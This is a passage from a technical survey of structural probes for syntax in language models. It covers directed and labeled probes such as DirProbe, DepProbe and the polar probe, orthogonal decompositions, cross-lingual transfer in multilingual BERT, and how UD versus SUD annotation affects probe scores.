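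The same test would be easy to run for syntax. A researcher could take a trained Poincaré probe, compute plain squared distances between the vectors Bh, and decode the trees again. If UUAS hardly fell, the probe would have found a better linear map, as the RBF probe did. If UUAS fell sharply, the trained probe would depend on its non-linear distance. Comparing it with the ReLU, sigmoid and tanh probes on BERT with random weights would then show whether the hyperbolic form has any advantage over them.

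## Recovering direction and labels, and separating syntax from other information

Tree distances leave out the direction and label of each edge. In "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog", each animal is one step from "chased", so even perfect distances don't show which one did the chasing. Later probes recover both direction and label, and one also separates the directions in the embedding space that carry syntax from those that carry other information.

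### Using depth to choose heads

Hewitt and Manning's depth probe can supply the missing direction. Kulmizev and colleagues (2020) combined it with the distance probe in a method that *Probing for Labeled Dependency Trees* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank, 2022) describes under the name DirProbe. DirProbe makes the shallowest word the root, rules out any head that is deeper than its dependent, and then finds the directed tree with the smallest total distance.

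Depths can correct mistakes in the distances. In the earlier invented example, the minimum spanning tree wrongly joined "the" to "chased", but the predicted depths were in the right order. Since "the" is deeper than "cat", it cannot be the head of "cat". Choosing the nearest shallower word as each word's head attaches "cat" to "chased" and "the" to "cat", so every word gets the correct head.

DirProbe finds the tree with the Chu–Liu–Edmonds algorithm, a standard method for directed trees. Unless two words have the same depth, attaching each word to its nearest shallower word is simpler and gives the same tree. This works because every head is shallower than its dependent, so the links can't form a loop.

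### Reading the label from the dependent

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues built their own probe, DepProbe, to add labels. Every word except the root has exactly one head, so they treat the relation as a property of the dependent: "dog" is a subject and "A" is a determiner. DepProbe has two matrices. B gives distances, as before, and L turns each word's vector into a probability for each relation, with "root" as one of the options. Decoding has three steps:

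1. Choose the word with the highest probability of "root".
2. Run Prim's algorithm from that word. Each time it links a new word to the tree, the word already in the tree becomes the head.
3. Give each new word its most probable label other than "root".

With the invented distances, this gives the same tree as before, with a UUAS of 75%. But "the" and "cat" both have the wrong head, because the edge between them points the wrong way. The labeled attachment score (LAS), the share of edges with the right head and label, is therefore at most 50%. The unlabeled attachment score (UAS) requires only the right head.

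Müller-Eberstein and colleagues tested the probes on multilingual BERT, using treebanks in 13 languages. On the English development sentences, B did best on layer 6, with a UUAS of 78, and L on layer 7, where it labeled 86% of words correctly. They used these layers for all languages and compared the probes with a full parser that also adjusts the language model's own weights:

| Method | Trained parameters | Mean UAS | Mean LAS |
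|---|---|---|---|
| DirProbe | 197,000 | about 70 | no labels |
| DepProbe | 127,000 | 67 | 60 |
| Full parser | 183 million | 91 | 88 |

These scores include punctuation, which most probing studies leave out. DirProbe probably leads in UAS because it has a depth for every word, while DepProbe has only a predicted root. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues instead attribute the lead to DirProbe's more complex decoder. When DepProbe picks the wrong root, it also reverses every edge between that word and the true root, and it was 14 points less accurate than the parser at recognising roots. It often confused a verb at the root of the sentence with the main verb of a subordinate clause.

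The distance function is also worth checking when reimplementing DepProbe, because the published formula takes the square root of the squared distance, and unsquared distances cannot fit a branching tree exactly.

High label accuracy is weak evidence that a probe has recovered syntax, because the word alone is often enough to predict the label. "The", for example, is almost always a determiner. DepProbe performed nearly as well as the parser on most relations marked by function words, which Müller-Eberstein and colleagues attribute to the small number of words involved. For the copula relation, it was 85% accurate in English, where the word is nearly always a form of "be", but 65% accurate in Japanese, where more words can fill the role. Its success with subjects is better evidence of syntax, since a noun such as "dog" can be a subject or an object depending on the sentence.

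*Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (2023) adds three baselines for DepProbe by training the same probe on multilingual BERT's context-free layer, on a version of the model with all its weights randomised, and on a version that keeps only the trained token embeddings.

### Which relations a distance probe finds

Labels are also useful for analysing a probe that was never trained on them. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* scores an ordinary distance probe separately on each of 42 relations in the Penn Treebank. Recovery varied widely. Fixed expressions and passive auxiliaries (the "was" in "was chased") were among the easiest edges to find, and adverbial clauses were among the hardest. The probe also recovered objects better than subjects.

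Three properties account for 74% of the variation between relations in BERT-base: the average distance between the two words in the sentence (on a logarithmic scale), the spread of those distances, and the diversity of the heads. The diversity measure counts similar words as partly the same, so a relation whose heads are all verbs of motion scores lower than one whose heads are unrelated verbs. The results were similar for four other models, including GPT-J. Frequency doesn't explain the differences between relations, since adverbial clauses are about as common as passive auxiliaries.

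Diversity among the dependents made labeling harder for DepProbe but had no comparable effect on finding edges. The effect on labeling makes sense because DepProbe reads the label from the dependent's own vector. For edges, the 2026 paper conjectures that the explanation involves attention. In BERT, the attention patterns that resemble syntax mostly run from a dependent to its head, and finding the head may be harder when the heads' vectors point in many different directions.

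Long edges in the mapped space are not necessarily hard to recover. Among these three relations, recovery tends to be better for those with longer edges in Coenen and colleagues' measurements of BERT-large, although the probes and models differ.

### The polar probe: labels as directions

DepProbe needs a separate matrix for labels, whereas the polar probe that Diego-Simón and colleagues introduced in 2024 uses a single matrix. The distance between two mapped words shows whether an edge connects them, and the direction from one to the other shows the relation and which word is the head. Chi, Hewitt and Manning had already found in 2020 that edge vectors form clusters by relation without training on labels.

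The probe adds an angular loss to the structural loss:

```
edge vector     s = B(h_dependent − h_head)

angular loss    = average over pairs of edges of ( cos(s, s′) − t )²
                  t = 1 if both edges have the same relation
                  t = 0 if they have different relations

total loss      = structural loss + 10 × angular loss
```

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The loss is contrastive, meaning it pulls matching examples together and pushes others apart. The pairs include edges from different sentences, so all subject edges should point in one direction and all object edges in a perpendicular one.

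A word like "yesterday" can come before or after its verb, so subtracting word embeddings in sentence order would give opposite vectors for the same relation. The original formula leaves the order of subtraction unspecified, but *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* adds a factor of +1 or −1 that makes it consistent.

After training, Diego-Simón and colleagues average the edge vectors of each relation into a prototype. For each edge in the decoded tree, they choose the relation whose prototype has the largest absolute cosine with the edge vector, and the cosine's sign shows which word is the head. For example, if the vector from "chased" to "dog" has a cosine of 0.9 with the subject prototype, "dog" is the subject of "chased", and at −0.9 the roles would be reversed. Because the probe decides each direction separately, the heads might not form a valid tree, whereas DepProbe's always do.

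They tested the probe on the English Web Treebank. One score, AUC, is the probability that two edges of the same relation have a higher cosine than two edges of different relations, so 50% is chance:

| Vectors | AUC for relation type |
|---|---|
| Polar probe | 95% |
| No probe | 80% |
| Structural probe | 74% |
| Polar probe on an untrained model | 50% |

The results from the untrained model show that the probe cannot create these directions without useful vectors. The 80% for raw vectors probably reflects parts of speech, since nouns lie near other nouns and verbs near other verbs. The structural probe may do worse because its loss rewards perpendicular edges within a sentence, even when those edges have the same relation.

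At layer 16, where all three models peaked, the polar probe's LAS was 70.2 for BERT-large, 60.6 for Mistral-7B and 62.9 for Llama-2-7B. On Llama-2-7B, the polar probe's LAS was roughly 90% higher than that from the structural probe's edge vectors, while UUAS was about the same. Llama and Mistral process text from left to right, so their vectors cannot depend on later words, although Diego-Simón and colleagues describe them as depending on the whole sentence. BERT-large may score higher because its vectors also use later words.

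The polar probe paper also says its probe matches DepProbe's performance. The comparison is loose, because DepProbe's mean LAS of 60 comes from multilingual BERT, covers 13 languages and includes punctuation. A fair test would run both probes on the same vectors and score them the same way.

*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* reports that the polar probe's accuracy on the subject-verb edge falls more slowly than the structural probe's as the distance between the two words grows, though the polar probe still fails on some simple controlled sentences. The paper suggests that learning the labels makes the polar probe rely less on surface cues.

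### Why parallel edges distort the distances

The two parts of the polar probe's loss conflict whenever a relation occurs twice in a sentence. In "A dog chased the cat", the squared distance between "A" and "the" is 4, the correct value, if the two determiner edges are perpendicular, but 2 if they are parallel.

To see what happens in between, suppose "A" is at the position of "dog" plus a step s₁, and "the" is at the position of "cat" plus a step s₂. Both steps have length 1 and are perpendicular to the other edges, and c is the cosine between them:

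```
A − the          = (dog − cat) + (s₁ − s₂)
squared distance = ‖dog − cat‖² + ‖s₁ − s₂‖²
                 = 2 + (2 − 2c)
                 = 4 − 2c
```

The other nine distances are correct for any value of c. Making the determiner steps longer would not help, because parallel steps of equal length cancel out.

Minimizing the joint loss requires a compromise between distances and labels. Suppose we apply it to this sentence alone, with a weight of 10 on the angular loss, which we average over all ordered pairs of the four edges. The part that depends on the cosine c is then 0.16c + 1.25(1 − c)². It is smallest when c is about 0.94, which puts "A" and "the" at a squared distance of 2.1. This is close to the solution that the angular loss alone would give. The balance will differ in real training, where one matrix is fit to thousands of sentences.

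Parallel steps can also make distances too large. In "I think you know he left", "know" heads a clause that depends on "think", and "left" heads one that depends on "know". If these two steps are parallel, their combined squared length is 4 instead of 2, but this does not change the recovered tree.

Cancellation can cause more errors. In "slept on Monday in Paris", "Monday" and "Paris" both attach to "slept" with the same relation, and each preposition attaches to its noun. If edges with the same relation pointed in exactly the same direction and had the same length, the two nouns would share one point and the two prepositions would share another. The minimum spanning tree would then link the nouns to each other and the prepositions to each other, so it could recover at most two of the four true edges.

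The polar probe recovers as many edges as the structural probe, so its trained map must keep most such words apart. DSpr calculated from the probe's own distances would be a better test of the compromise.

A more flexible rule could avoid some of the conflict. Wattenberg and Viégas describe linear relational embedding, in which one vector is approximately a linear function of the other, instead of the other plus a fixed step. The determiner steps from "dog" and "cat" could then be perpendicular and still follow a single rule. But two adjectives attached to the same noun would still be mapped to the same point.

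In 2026 Diego-Simón and colleagues changed the distance and the loss when they applied the polar probe to relations described in text, such as "The ball is left of the plane". They used unsquared distance, which suits parallel steps. If three objects stand in a row, two steps to the left correctly have a length of 2. But steps in different directions are too short, since one step left and one step down give √2 instead of 2. Their structural loss therefore rewards only the correct order of the distances. They also did not give the sibling relation in family trees its own direction.

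In an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the correlation with the true structure peaked at about 0.8 for distances and 0.5 to 0.7 for relation types. Both correlations fell as the number of objects or people increased. Moving a word's vector along a relation's direction also changed the probability of a correct answer, most strongly in the middle layers. These results concern spatial, family and similar relations, so they don't show that models use syntactic directions in the same way.

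### Splitting the matrix into a rotation and a scaling

A vector holds more than syntax, and an ordinary structural probe doesn't make clear which directions it uses. Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, address this with singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as B = U·D·Vᵀ. U and V are orthogonal, so they only rotate or reflect the space. D is diagonal, so it only stretches or shrinks each axis. U then drops out of the distance:

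```
‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² = (hᵢ − hⱼ)ᵀ V D Uᵀ U D Vᵀ (hᵢ − hⱼ)
              = (hᵢ − hⱼ)ᵀ V D² Vᵀ (hᵢ − hⱼ)          because UᵀU = I
              = ‖D Vᵀ(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²
```

The orthogonal probe therefore learns only V and the diagonal of D, called the scaling vector. It uses V to rotate the word vectors, then multiplies each new coordinate by its weight in the scaling vector. A coordinate with a weight of zero has no effect on the distance. A penalty during training keeps V close to orthogonal.

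This form can represent exactly the same distances as the original probe, but it also lets several tasks share one rotation while each has its own scaling vector. We can then see which coordinates each task uses. Decomposing separately trained probes would give each probe its own axes, which don't correspond to those of the others.

Limisiewicz and Mareček used this to compare syntax with the word hierarchy in WordNet, a database that links each word to more general ones. "Dog" and "cat" are two steps apart in the parse of "A dog chased the cat" and four steps apart in WordNet, through "canine", "carnivore" and "feline". After the same rotation, the squared distance between the two words should be 2 with the syntactic weights and 4 with the WordNet weights. They also trained probes for word position and for random trees.

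The table gives the best correlations across the layers of BERT-large, with a separate probe for each task:

| Task | Structural probe | Orthogonal probe | Coordinates kept (of 1,024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax, distance | .843 | .842 | 189 |
| Syntax, depth | .856 | .858 | 137 |
| Word hierarchy, distance | .816 | .803 | 263 |
| Word hierarchy, depth | .892 | .882 | 19 |
| Random trees, distance | .242 | .220 | 399 |
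| Random trees, depth | .206 | .136 | 259 |

The rotation is essential. With a scaling vector alone, the correlation for syntactic distance was .513, so syntax does not line up with the model's own coordinate axes.

Many of the remaining coordinates add little. With an extra penalty on the weights, 76 coordinates gave a correlation of .835 for syntactic distance. A single coordinate gave .822 for depth, so one direction in BERT-large comes close to ordering words by their depth in the tree.

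Training a probe on distance and depth together also produces directed trees. Using the same decoding as DirProbe, Limisiewicz and Mareček reached a UAS of 77.5 on English. Their UUAS was 80.9, compared with 82.5 for an orthogonal probe trained on distance alone.

### Testing memorisation with random trees

Because Hewitt and Liang's control tasks don't work for trees, Limisiewicz and Mareček gave each sentence a random tree, trained the probe on these trees, and scored it on the same sentences. Nothing in the vectors can predict a random tree, so a positive correlation must come from memorisation or, as they suggest, from general properties of trees. For example, if X and Y are one step apart, and so are Y and Z, then X and Z must be two steps apart.

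The orthogonal probe memorised slightly less, with a correlation of .220 for distance compared with .242 for the other probe. The difference is several times the variation between training runs. Neither probe could learn much of the random trees, which is reassuring for structural probes in general.

The syntax scores come from new sentences, whose trees the probe could not have memorised. The random-tree score therefore measures the probe's capacity and doesn't show how much of the syntax score is due to memorisation.

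### Does BERT keep syntax separate from word meaning?

When Limisiewicz and Mareček trained all eight tasks together on layer 16, the probe for syntactic distance kept 126 coordinates. The last column below shows how many of these each task would share if it chose its coordinates at random:

| Other task | Coordinates kept | Shared with syntactic distance | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax, depth | 62 | 48 | 8 |
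| Word position, distance | 70 | 23 | 9 |
| Word hierarchy, distance | 131 | 0 | 16 |
| Random trees, distance | 262 | 30 | 32 |

Syntax and the word hierarchy had no coordinates in common, which would almost never happen by chance. Syntax shared more coordinates with word position than expected by chance, plausibly because syntactically connected words are often neighbours. It shared about as many with random trees as expected by chance.

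The separation was also complete at layer 6, but it was weaker at layer 1 and almost absent at the top layer. Because the rotation was learned in training, the result shows that suitable separate axes exist, not that the model processes the two kinds of information separately.

Orthogonality can also be misleading without a control. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* proposes a geometry for categories such as "animal". But in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues obtained similar results from random directions. The random trees partially control for this in the BERT result, because they did overlap with syntax.

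The result also doesn't rule out that a syntactic probe relies on meaning. The WordNet task compares nouns with nouns and verbs with verbs, so it doesn't cover associations between a noun and a verb, such as "dog" and "chased".

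## Using one probe across languages

The studies described so far trained and tested each probe on the same language. With a multilingual model, researchers can run a harder test by training a probe on one language and using it to recover trees in another. If the probe recovers them, the model must encode some of the two languages' syntax in the same directions.

### Training on one language and testing on another

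The researcher trains B on one language's treebank, then applies it without further training to the model's vectors for another language. Decoding works as before.

In German, "a dog chased the cat" becomes "ein Hund die Katze jagte" after "that", with the verb last. Both nouns still attach to the verb and each article attaches to its noun, so all ten tree distances between words are the same as in English. A matrix trained on English therefore has to place "Hund" and "jagte" one unit apart, although two words separate them and "dog" and "chased" are adjacent in English.

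The transferred probe's score is meaningful only when compared with the scores of a probe trained on the target language and of the baselines. The target-language probe shows how much syntax a linear map can recover in that language, and the baselines show how much it can recover without a trained model.

In *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020) ran this test on Arabic, Chinese, Czech, English, Farsi, Finnish, French, German, Indonesian, Latvian and Spanish. Multilingual BERT's training text did not mark which words or sentences correspond across languages. The trees came from Universal Dependencies treebanks. The two baselines were the left-to-right chain and a version of multilingual BERT that kept its trained token embeddings but had random attention layers.

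| Probe trained on | Mean UUAS | Mean DSpr | Share of possible UUAS gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target language | 76.8 | 0.824 | 100% |
| All eleven languages together | 74.1 | 0.804 | 88% |
| The ten other languages | 70.4 | 0.786 | 70.5% |
| Best single other language | 68.5 | 0.777 | 62.3% |
| *Baseline: untrained model* | 52.9 | 0.649 | |
| *Baseline: chain* | 47.9 | 0.554 | |

The last column compares each probe's gain over the baseline with the gain of a probe trained on the target language:

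```
share = (transferred probe − baseline) / (target-language probe − baseline)
```

The baseline is the better of the two for each language, and its average is 54.9. The shares are higher on DSpr, at 73% for the best single language and 79% for the ten others.

The averages hide large differences between languages, as these UUAS scores show:

| Target | Better baseline | Best single source | Ten other languages | Target language |
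|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 55.3 | 75.8 (French) | 75.5 | 79.4 |
| Latvian | 53.0 | 73.2 (Czech) | 73.7 | 77.1 |
| Arabic | 57.1 | 68.6 (Czech) | 70.4 | 72.8 |
| English | 57.4 | 65.4 (French) | 68.9 | 80.1 |
| Chinese | 44.2 | 51.1 (English) | 51.3 | 66.3 |

For Chinese, the best transferred probe scores only 6.9 points above the chain, which is 31% of the possible gain. The joint probe reaches only 57.8, even though its training data included Chinese trees. Transfer to English is also surprisingly poor, at 35%, although probes trained on English transfer well to other languages.

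### How much the subspaces overlap

Chi and colleagues also compared the subspaces directly, using principal angles. The first principal angle between two subspaces is the smallest angle between a direction in one and a direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. These angles average 0° for identical subspaces and 90° for completely perpendicular ones.

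The average angle between two languages' subspaces ranged from 54° for French and Spanish to 62° for Czech and Chinese. Two random 128-dimensional subspaces of multilingual BERT's 768-dimensional space would average about 69°, so at that rank the languages' subspaces are only somewhat closer than chance. But the average counts every direction equally, while B stretches some directions much more than others, so two probes can share the directions that matter most for distances and still have a large average angle.

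Probes also transferred better between languages with closer subspaces. For each target, Chi and colleagues ranked the source languages by angle and by transfer score, then correlated the two rankings. The mean Spearman correlation was 0.78 for UUAS and 0.82 for DSpr. According to their appendix, these rankings include the target language itself, which always comes first in both because its angle with itself is zero and its own probe scores highest. With eleven languages, this match alone would give an average correlation of 0.25 if the other ten were in random order. Removing it lowers the correlations to about 0.71 and 0.76, which is still a clear relationship.

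### Relations that cluster without labels

The structural loss does not push all subject edges to point the same way, so if they do, the pattern must come from the model's vectors.

Chi and colleagues trained a 32-dimensional probe on all eleven languages and computed the edge vector B(h_head − h_dependent) for 100,000 edges. They plotted these vectors in two dimensions with t-SNE, which keeps near neighbours together but distorts larger distances. The vectors formed clusters that mostly matched the relations in Universal Dependencies, with subjects separate from objects, for example, and each cluster contained edges from several languages. Spanish edges also formed clear clusters when the probe was trained only on the other ten languages.

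The clusters depart from the annotation scheme in several ways:

- **Adjectives** split into those before the noun and those after it, which Universal Dependencies treats as one relation.
- **Determiners** split into definite articles, indefinite articles, possessives and demonstratives. Definite articles at the start of a sentence formed a further group.
- **Negatives** such as "not" formed their own cluster instead of joining the other adverbs. An earlier version of Universal Dependencies had a separate label for them.
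- **Relative pronouns**, as in "the man who is hungry", clustered with subordinating words such as "that", although the scheme labels the first as a subject and the second as a marker.
- **Phrases of time, place and manner** fell mostly with subjects when they came early in the sentence and with objects otherwise.

Some of these are distinctions that linguists recognise. The splits by position look more like word order than grammar.

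In the untrained model, used as a control, many clusters contained a single word, such as "for" or the French "pour", and the languages overlapped little. As a second control, Chi and colleagues replaced the probe with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation without using any trees. The main groups remained, but subjects and objects overlapped, and adjectives after the noun split up by language. The probe therefore makes the shared grammatical pattern clearer, though much of the clustering appears without it.

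This evidence is qualitative. Chi and colleagues didn't measure how well the clusters agree with the labels, and they saw no clear trends when they used principal components instead of t-SNE for the final plot. The relations also depend on annotation, because the treebank determines which pairs of words count as edges and which word is the head.

### One rotation for all languages, or one for each

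Transfer can fail even if two languages encode trees in the same way, because the relevant directions may be rotated relative to each other. Limisiewicz and Mareček (2021), in *Examining Cross-lingual Contextual Embeddings with Orthogonal Structural Probes*, tested this with their orthogonal probe, which splits B into a rotation and a set of weights. They used nine languages, with 4,000 sentences from each, and compared three arrangements on multilingual BERT:

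| What the languages share | Mean DSpr | Change for Chinese | Change for Basque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.828 | | |
| Weights only | 0.828 | 0.000 | +0.001 |
| Weights and rotation | 0.813 | −0.039 | −0.032 |

Using one probe for all the languages did not lower the scores for English and Finnish, and lowered those for French and Spanish by less than 0.01. The drop was larger for languages that differ more from English in the *World Atlas of Language Structures*, a database of grammatical features. The amount of Wikipedia text in a language predicted the drop less well.

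Chi and colleagues' joint probe lost more on Chinese, at 0.060. This may be because they simply combined the treebanks, so larger ones, such as the Czech treebank, had more influence on B.

Limisiewicz and Mareček conclude from the second row that the languages' representations have the same shape and differ only by a rotation, but the result supports a weaker claim. The probe learns a separate rotation for each language from that language's trees, so a given coordinate need not represent the same relation in two languages. Sharing the weights mainly means that the probe stretches each language's chosen directions by the same set of amounts.

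Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Are Structural Concepts Universal in Transformer Language Models?*, ran a stricter test. They averaged the mapped vectors for each word class and each relation, then looked for a rotation that would align one language's averages with the matching averages in another. Across 43 languages in multilingual BERT and 20 in LLaMA 7B, the alignment was much better than when they deliberately mismatched the averages. The languages' layouts correspond but need a rotation to line up, which is consistent with the partial transfer that Chi and colleagues found.

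Whether languages can share a rotation matters in practice, because learning a new one takes annotated sentences. Limisiewicz and Mareček used their distance and depth probes to parse five languages whose trees they had left out of training. With a shared rotation, the probe found the right head for 52.9% of words in Chinese and 70.8% in Slovene. With a separate, untrained rotation, the scores were 34% to 41%. The separate rotation needed somewhere between 100 and 1,000 annotated sentences in the target language to match the shared one. With 1,000 sentences, a parser that also adjusted the language model's weights did much better, scoring 80.1% on Chinese.

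### Other explanations for transfer

Chi and colleagues conclude that multilingual masked language models "learn certain linguistic universals". Transfer could also arise in less interesting ways.

The 68.5 in the first table uses the best of ten source languages for each target, which nobody could know in advance. Averaging over all 110 language pairs in the appendix gives 60.7, or about 27% of the possible gain instead of 62.3%. In 22 pairs, the transferred probe scored below the baseline. An Arabic probe, for example, reached 47.2 on English, compared with 57.4 for the untrained model. On DSpr, only eight pairs fell below the baseline, all involving Chinese.

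The probe trained on the ten other languages avoids this problem because it requires no choice of source. Neither that choice nor resemblance between related languages, such as Spanish and French, can explain most of the transfer. Arabic, Chinese, Finnish and Indonesian each belong to a family with no other member in the sample, and for these four the probe still recovers 66% of the possible gain, compared with 73% for the seven Indo-European languages. Shared word fragments can't explain most of the transfer either, because a Czech probe scores 11.5 points above the baseline on Arabic, which uses a different script.

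Word order is harder to rule out as an explanation, because a matrix that places neighbouring words close together will find many edges in any language. The chain baseline measures this effect directly, and the best transferred probes beat it by 20.6 points on average. They also beat the untrained model, which still has information about word identity and position, by 15.6 points. Most of the gain must therefore involve something the attention layers learned.

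Chi and colleagues used French, where adjectives can come before or after the noun, to test whether what the probes learned depends on word order. They found that an unfamiliar order did almost no harm. Probes trained on six languages that nearly always put the adjective first found 84.3% of French edges in that order and 86.2% in the other. Probes trained on Arabic, Farsi and Indonesian, where the adjective usually follows the noun, found 88.1% in the familiar order and 86.6% in the unfamiliar one.

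Adjectives are an easy case, though, because they usually stand next to their noun. The probe's distance is the same in both directions, so a probe that merely favoured joining neighbouring words would also pass the test. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* reports that the accuracy of English probes falls steeply over the first few words of separation. A better test would use edges whose length changes with word order, such as the one between "Hund" and "jagte", and report the chain's score on the same edges.

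Other evidence suggests that word order does matter. *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?* (2019) trained part-of-speech taggers on one language, tested them on another, and found that they transferred best between languages with the same order of subject, verb and object. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) found attention heads in Llama 3 and Aya Expanse that influence a translation's word order but are largely insensitive to its language. The representations that languages share in a model may therefore include one of word order.

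The remaining worry is that the annotation rules make transfer easier. Universal Dependencies aims to give equivalent sentences the same tree in every language, so an article attaches to its noun in both English and German. This makes a fair comparison possible, but even if the model's vectors encoded only part of speech and position, in the same way for all languages, a probe could learn from English to join each article to the nearest noun and each noun to the nearest verb. It would then recover many edges in French. The untrained model doesn't control for this, because a model has to be trained before its vectors mark both "dog" and "chien" as nouns. The missing baseline is a probe trained on one language and tested on another, using vectors that contain only part of speech and position.

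Xu, Gui and colleagues (2022) provide a partial check in *Cross-Linguistic Syntactic Difference in Multilingual BERT*. They did not use a structural probe, but measured how much the edge vectors for each relation differ between 24 languages. They compared the results with a measure of grammatical difference that linguists had built independently of Universal Dependencies. The correlation was 0.80 at layer 7, 0.72 at layer 0, where the vectors have no context, and 0.68 in the untrained model. Most of the agreement therefore does not depend on learned syntax, and the trained layers add a modest amount.

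Multilingual BERT encodes part of the Universal Dependencies tree in directions that several language families share, but the evidence doesn't show that these relations are universal. The overlap is weakest for languages that differ most from the European ones in the model's training data. Seven of the eleven languages are Indo-European, and Chi and colleagues acknowledge that the sample doesn't represent the world's languages.

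### Multilingual large language models

Structural probing of recent models has focused mostly on English, as in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*. Nobody appears to have repeated the full transfer experiment or tried the polar probe across languages on a current multilingual model.

The nearest result is for mGPT, a left-to-right model with 1.3 billion parameters. *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* trained a separate DepProbe for each of five languages. On ordinary text, mGPT's labeled attachment scores were within half a point of multilingual BERT's in German and Russian (79.9 and 69.6), but almost 16 points lower in English (52.2). So probes can recover trees from such a model in several languages, but separate probes can't show whether the languages share a subspace.

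Anyone who runs the transfer test should first check that each language's own probe works. Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, trained probes to detect errors in subject–verb agreement in 17 languages, using the 1.7-billion-parameter model XGLM. Probes transferred less well between less similar languages, with a correlation of −0.66. But the probes for Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic were no better than chance on their own languages, and three of these languages were among the four most distant from the rest. Excluding the four languages whose probes failed weakened the correlation to −0.47. Rahbar couldn't tell how much of this change came from removing bad probes rather than from narrowing the range of languages.

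The same problem may affect Chi and colleagues' results in a milder form, since the Arabic probe has the smallest gain over the baseline on its own language and also transfers worst to other languages on average. Rahbar also warns against treating pairs of languages as independent observations. One effect in that study had a p-value of 0.0006 when calculated over 272 language pairs, but 0.155 over the 17 languages.

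Studies of individual grammatical features have found that newer models share some representations across languages. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (*Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, 2025) examined features such as number, gender and tense in Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B, and found that different languages shared up to half of the most influential directions for a feature. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, 2025) compared 57 languages and found that structurally similar ones share more of the units that respond to subject–verb agreement.

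The closest successor to Chi and colleagues' experiment is *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, 2026), which does not require a treebank. The researchers built pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical property, such as "the man" and "the men". In each language, they searched for a single direction along which swapping the two sentences' values changes the model's next word, for instance from "is" to "are", and then made the same swap in other languages. Across four models and 15 languages, directions found in one language worked in others significantly better than in control tasks, and worked best between grammatically similar languages.

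Because these directions come from the model's own predictions, shared annotation rules can't explain why they transfer. Similar word order and vocabulary still could, since Boguraev and colleagues found that grammatical similarity, shared word fragments and related vocabulary all rise together, though some transfer occurred between languages with different scripts. The experiment covers only number, gender and one type of question, so it doesn't show whether current models also share the geometry of whole trees.

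## Choosing the grammar the probe is trained on

A structural probe can only find the kind of tree that its treebank contains. Linguists disagree about how to draw these trees, so two researchers can probe the same model with the same sentences and get different scores.

### Two trees for one phrase

Universal Dependencies (UD) makes content words the heads. Gerdes, Guillaume and colleagues (2018), in *SUD or Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies*, proposed an alternative, known as SUD, that chooses heads by where words can occur in a sentence. This makes many function words heads. The schemes treat "has chased the cat from the room" differently:

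```
UD                          SUD

chased                      has
├── has                     └── chased
├── cat                         ├── cat
│   └── the                     │   └── the
└── room                        └── from
    ├── from                        └── room
    └── the                             └── the
```

UD connects "chased" directly to "room", while Surface Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD) connects them through "from". SUD also reverses the edge between "has" and "chased". *Correspondences between SUD and UD* lists the relations that SUD reverses: those involving auxiliaries, prepositions, copulas such as "is", and markers such as "that". Articles depend on their nouns in both schemes, so "A dog chased the cat" has the same tree in each.

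UD links content words to each other because those links stay the same whether a language uses a preposition like "from" or a case ending, whereas SUD trees differ between the two.

If we ignore the direction of the edges, the two trees share five of their six edges. But the deepest word is at depth 2 in the UD tree and depth 4 in the SUD tree. Probing distances instead of heads, as Hewitt and Manning did, reduces the effect of such disagreements but doesn't remove it.

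### Which scheme fits BERT and ELMo better

In *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020) compared the two schemes on treebanks in 13 languages. They probed multilingual BERT and a separate ELMo model for each language. For each layer and scheme, they extracted directed trees with DirProbe and measured the share of words with the right head (UAS).

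Universal Dependencies scored higher on average. In BERT, its lead appeared at layer 3 and reached 3 points at layer 7. With a learned average of all layers, the lead was 4 points. In ELMo, the lead appeared only at layer 2, the last layer.

UD's lead over SUD varied widely between languages. It was 10 points or more for Italian and Japanese in BERT's best layers. SUD fitted better for Basque, Turkish and, to a lesser extent, Finnish. SUD's advantage was largest in BERT's first four and last two layers, and small in layers 7 and 8, where scores were highest. The result for Turkish is uncertain, because the paper also gives BERT scores of 52 for UD and 43 for SUD.

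These differences follow the shapes of the trees:

| Language | Average height, UD | Average height, SUD |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 4.40 | 8.18 |
| Italian | 4.21 | 6.28 |
| Basque | 3.49 | 4.18 |
| Korean | 3.86 | 4.07 |
| Turkish | 3.01 | 3.37 |

Across the 13 languages, UD's lead over SUD correlated at 0.82 with how much the average tree height increased from UD to SUD. Japanese has many postpositions (the counterpart of prepositions), and each can add a level to a SUD tree. Turkish mostly uses word endings instead, so its trees change little.

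### Why a higher score need not reveal the model's grammar

The scores depend partly on how easily this kind of probe can recover each kind of tree, so they aren't enough to show that BERT's own grammar resembles UD.

SUD trees are not harder to parse in general. When Kulmizev and colleagues trained full parsers that also adjusted BERT's weights, UAS did not differ significantly between UD (89.9) and SUD (89.6). The amount of training data doesn't explain the gap either, since the gap barely changed when they cut every treebank to 3,664 sentences. Shorter edges don't explain UD's advantage, because its edges are slightly longer on average.

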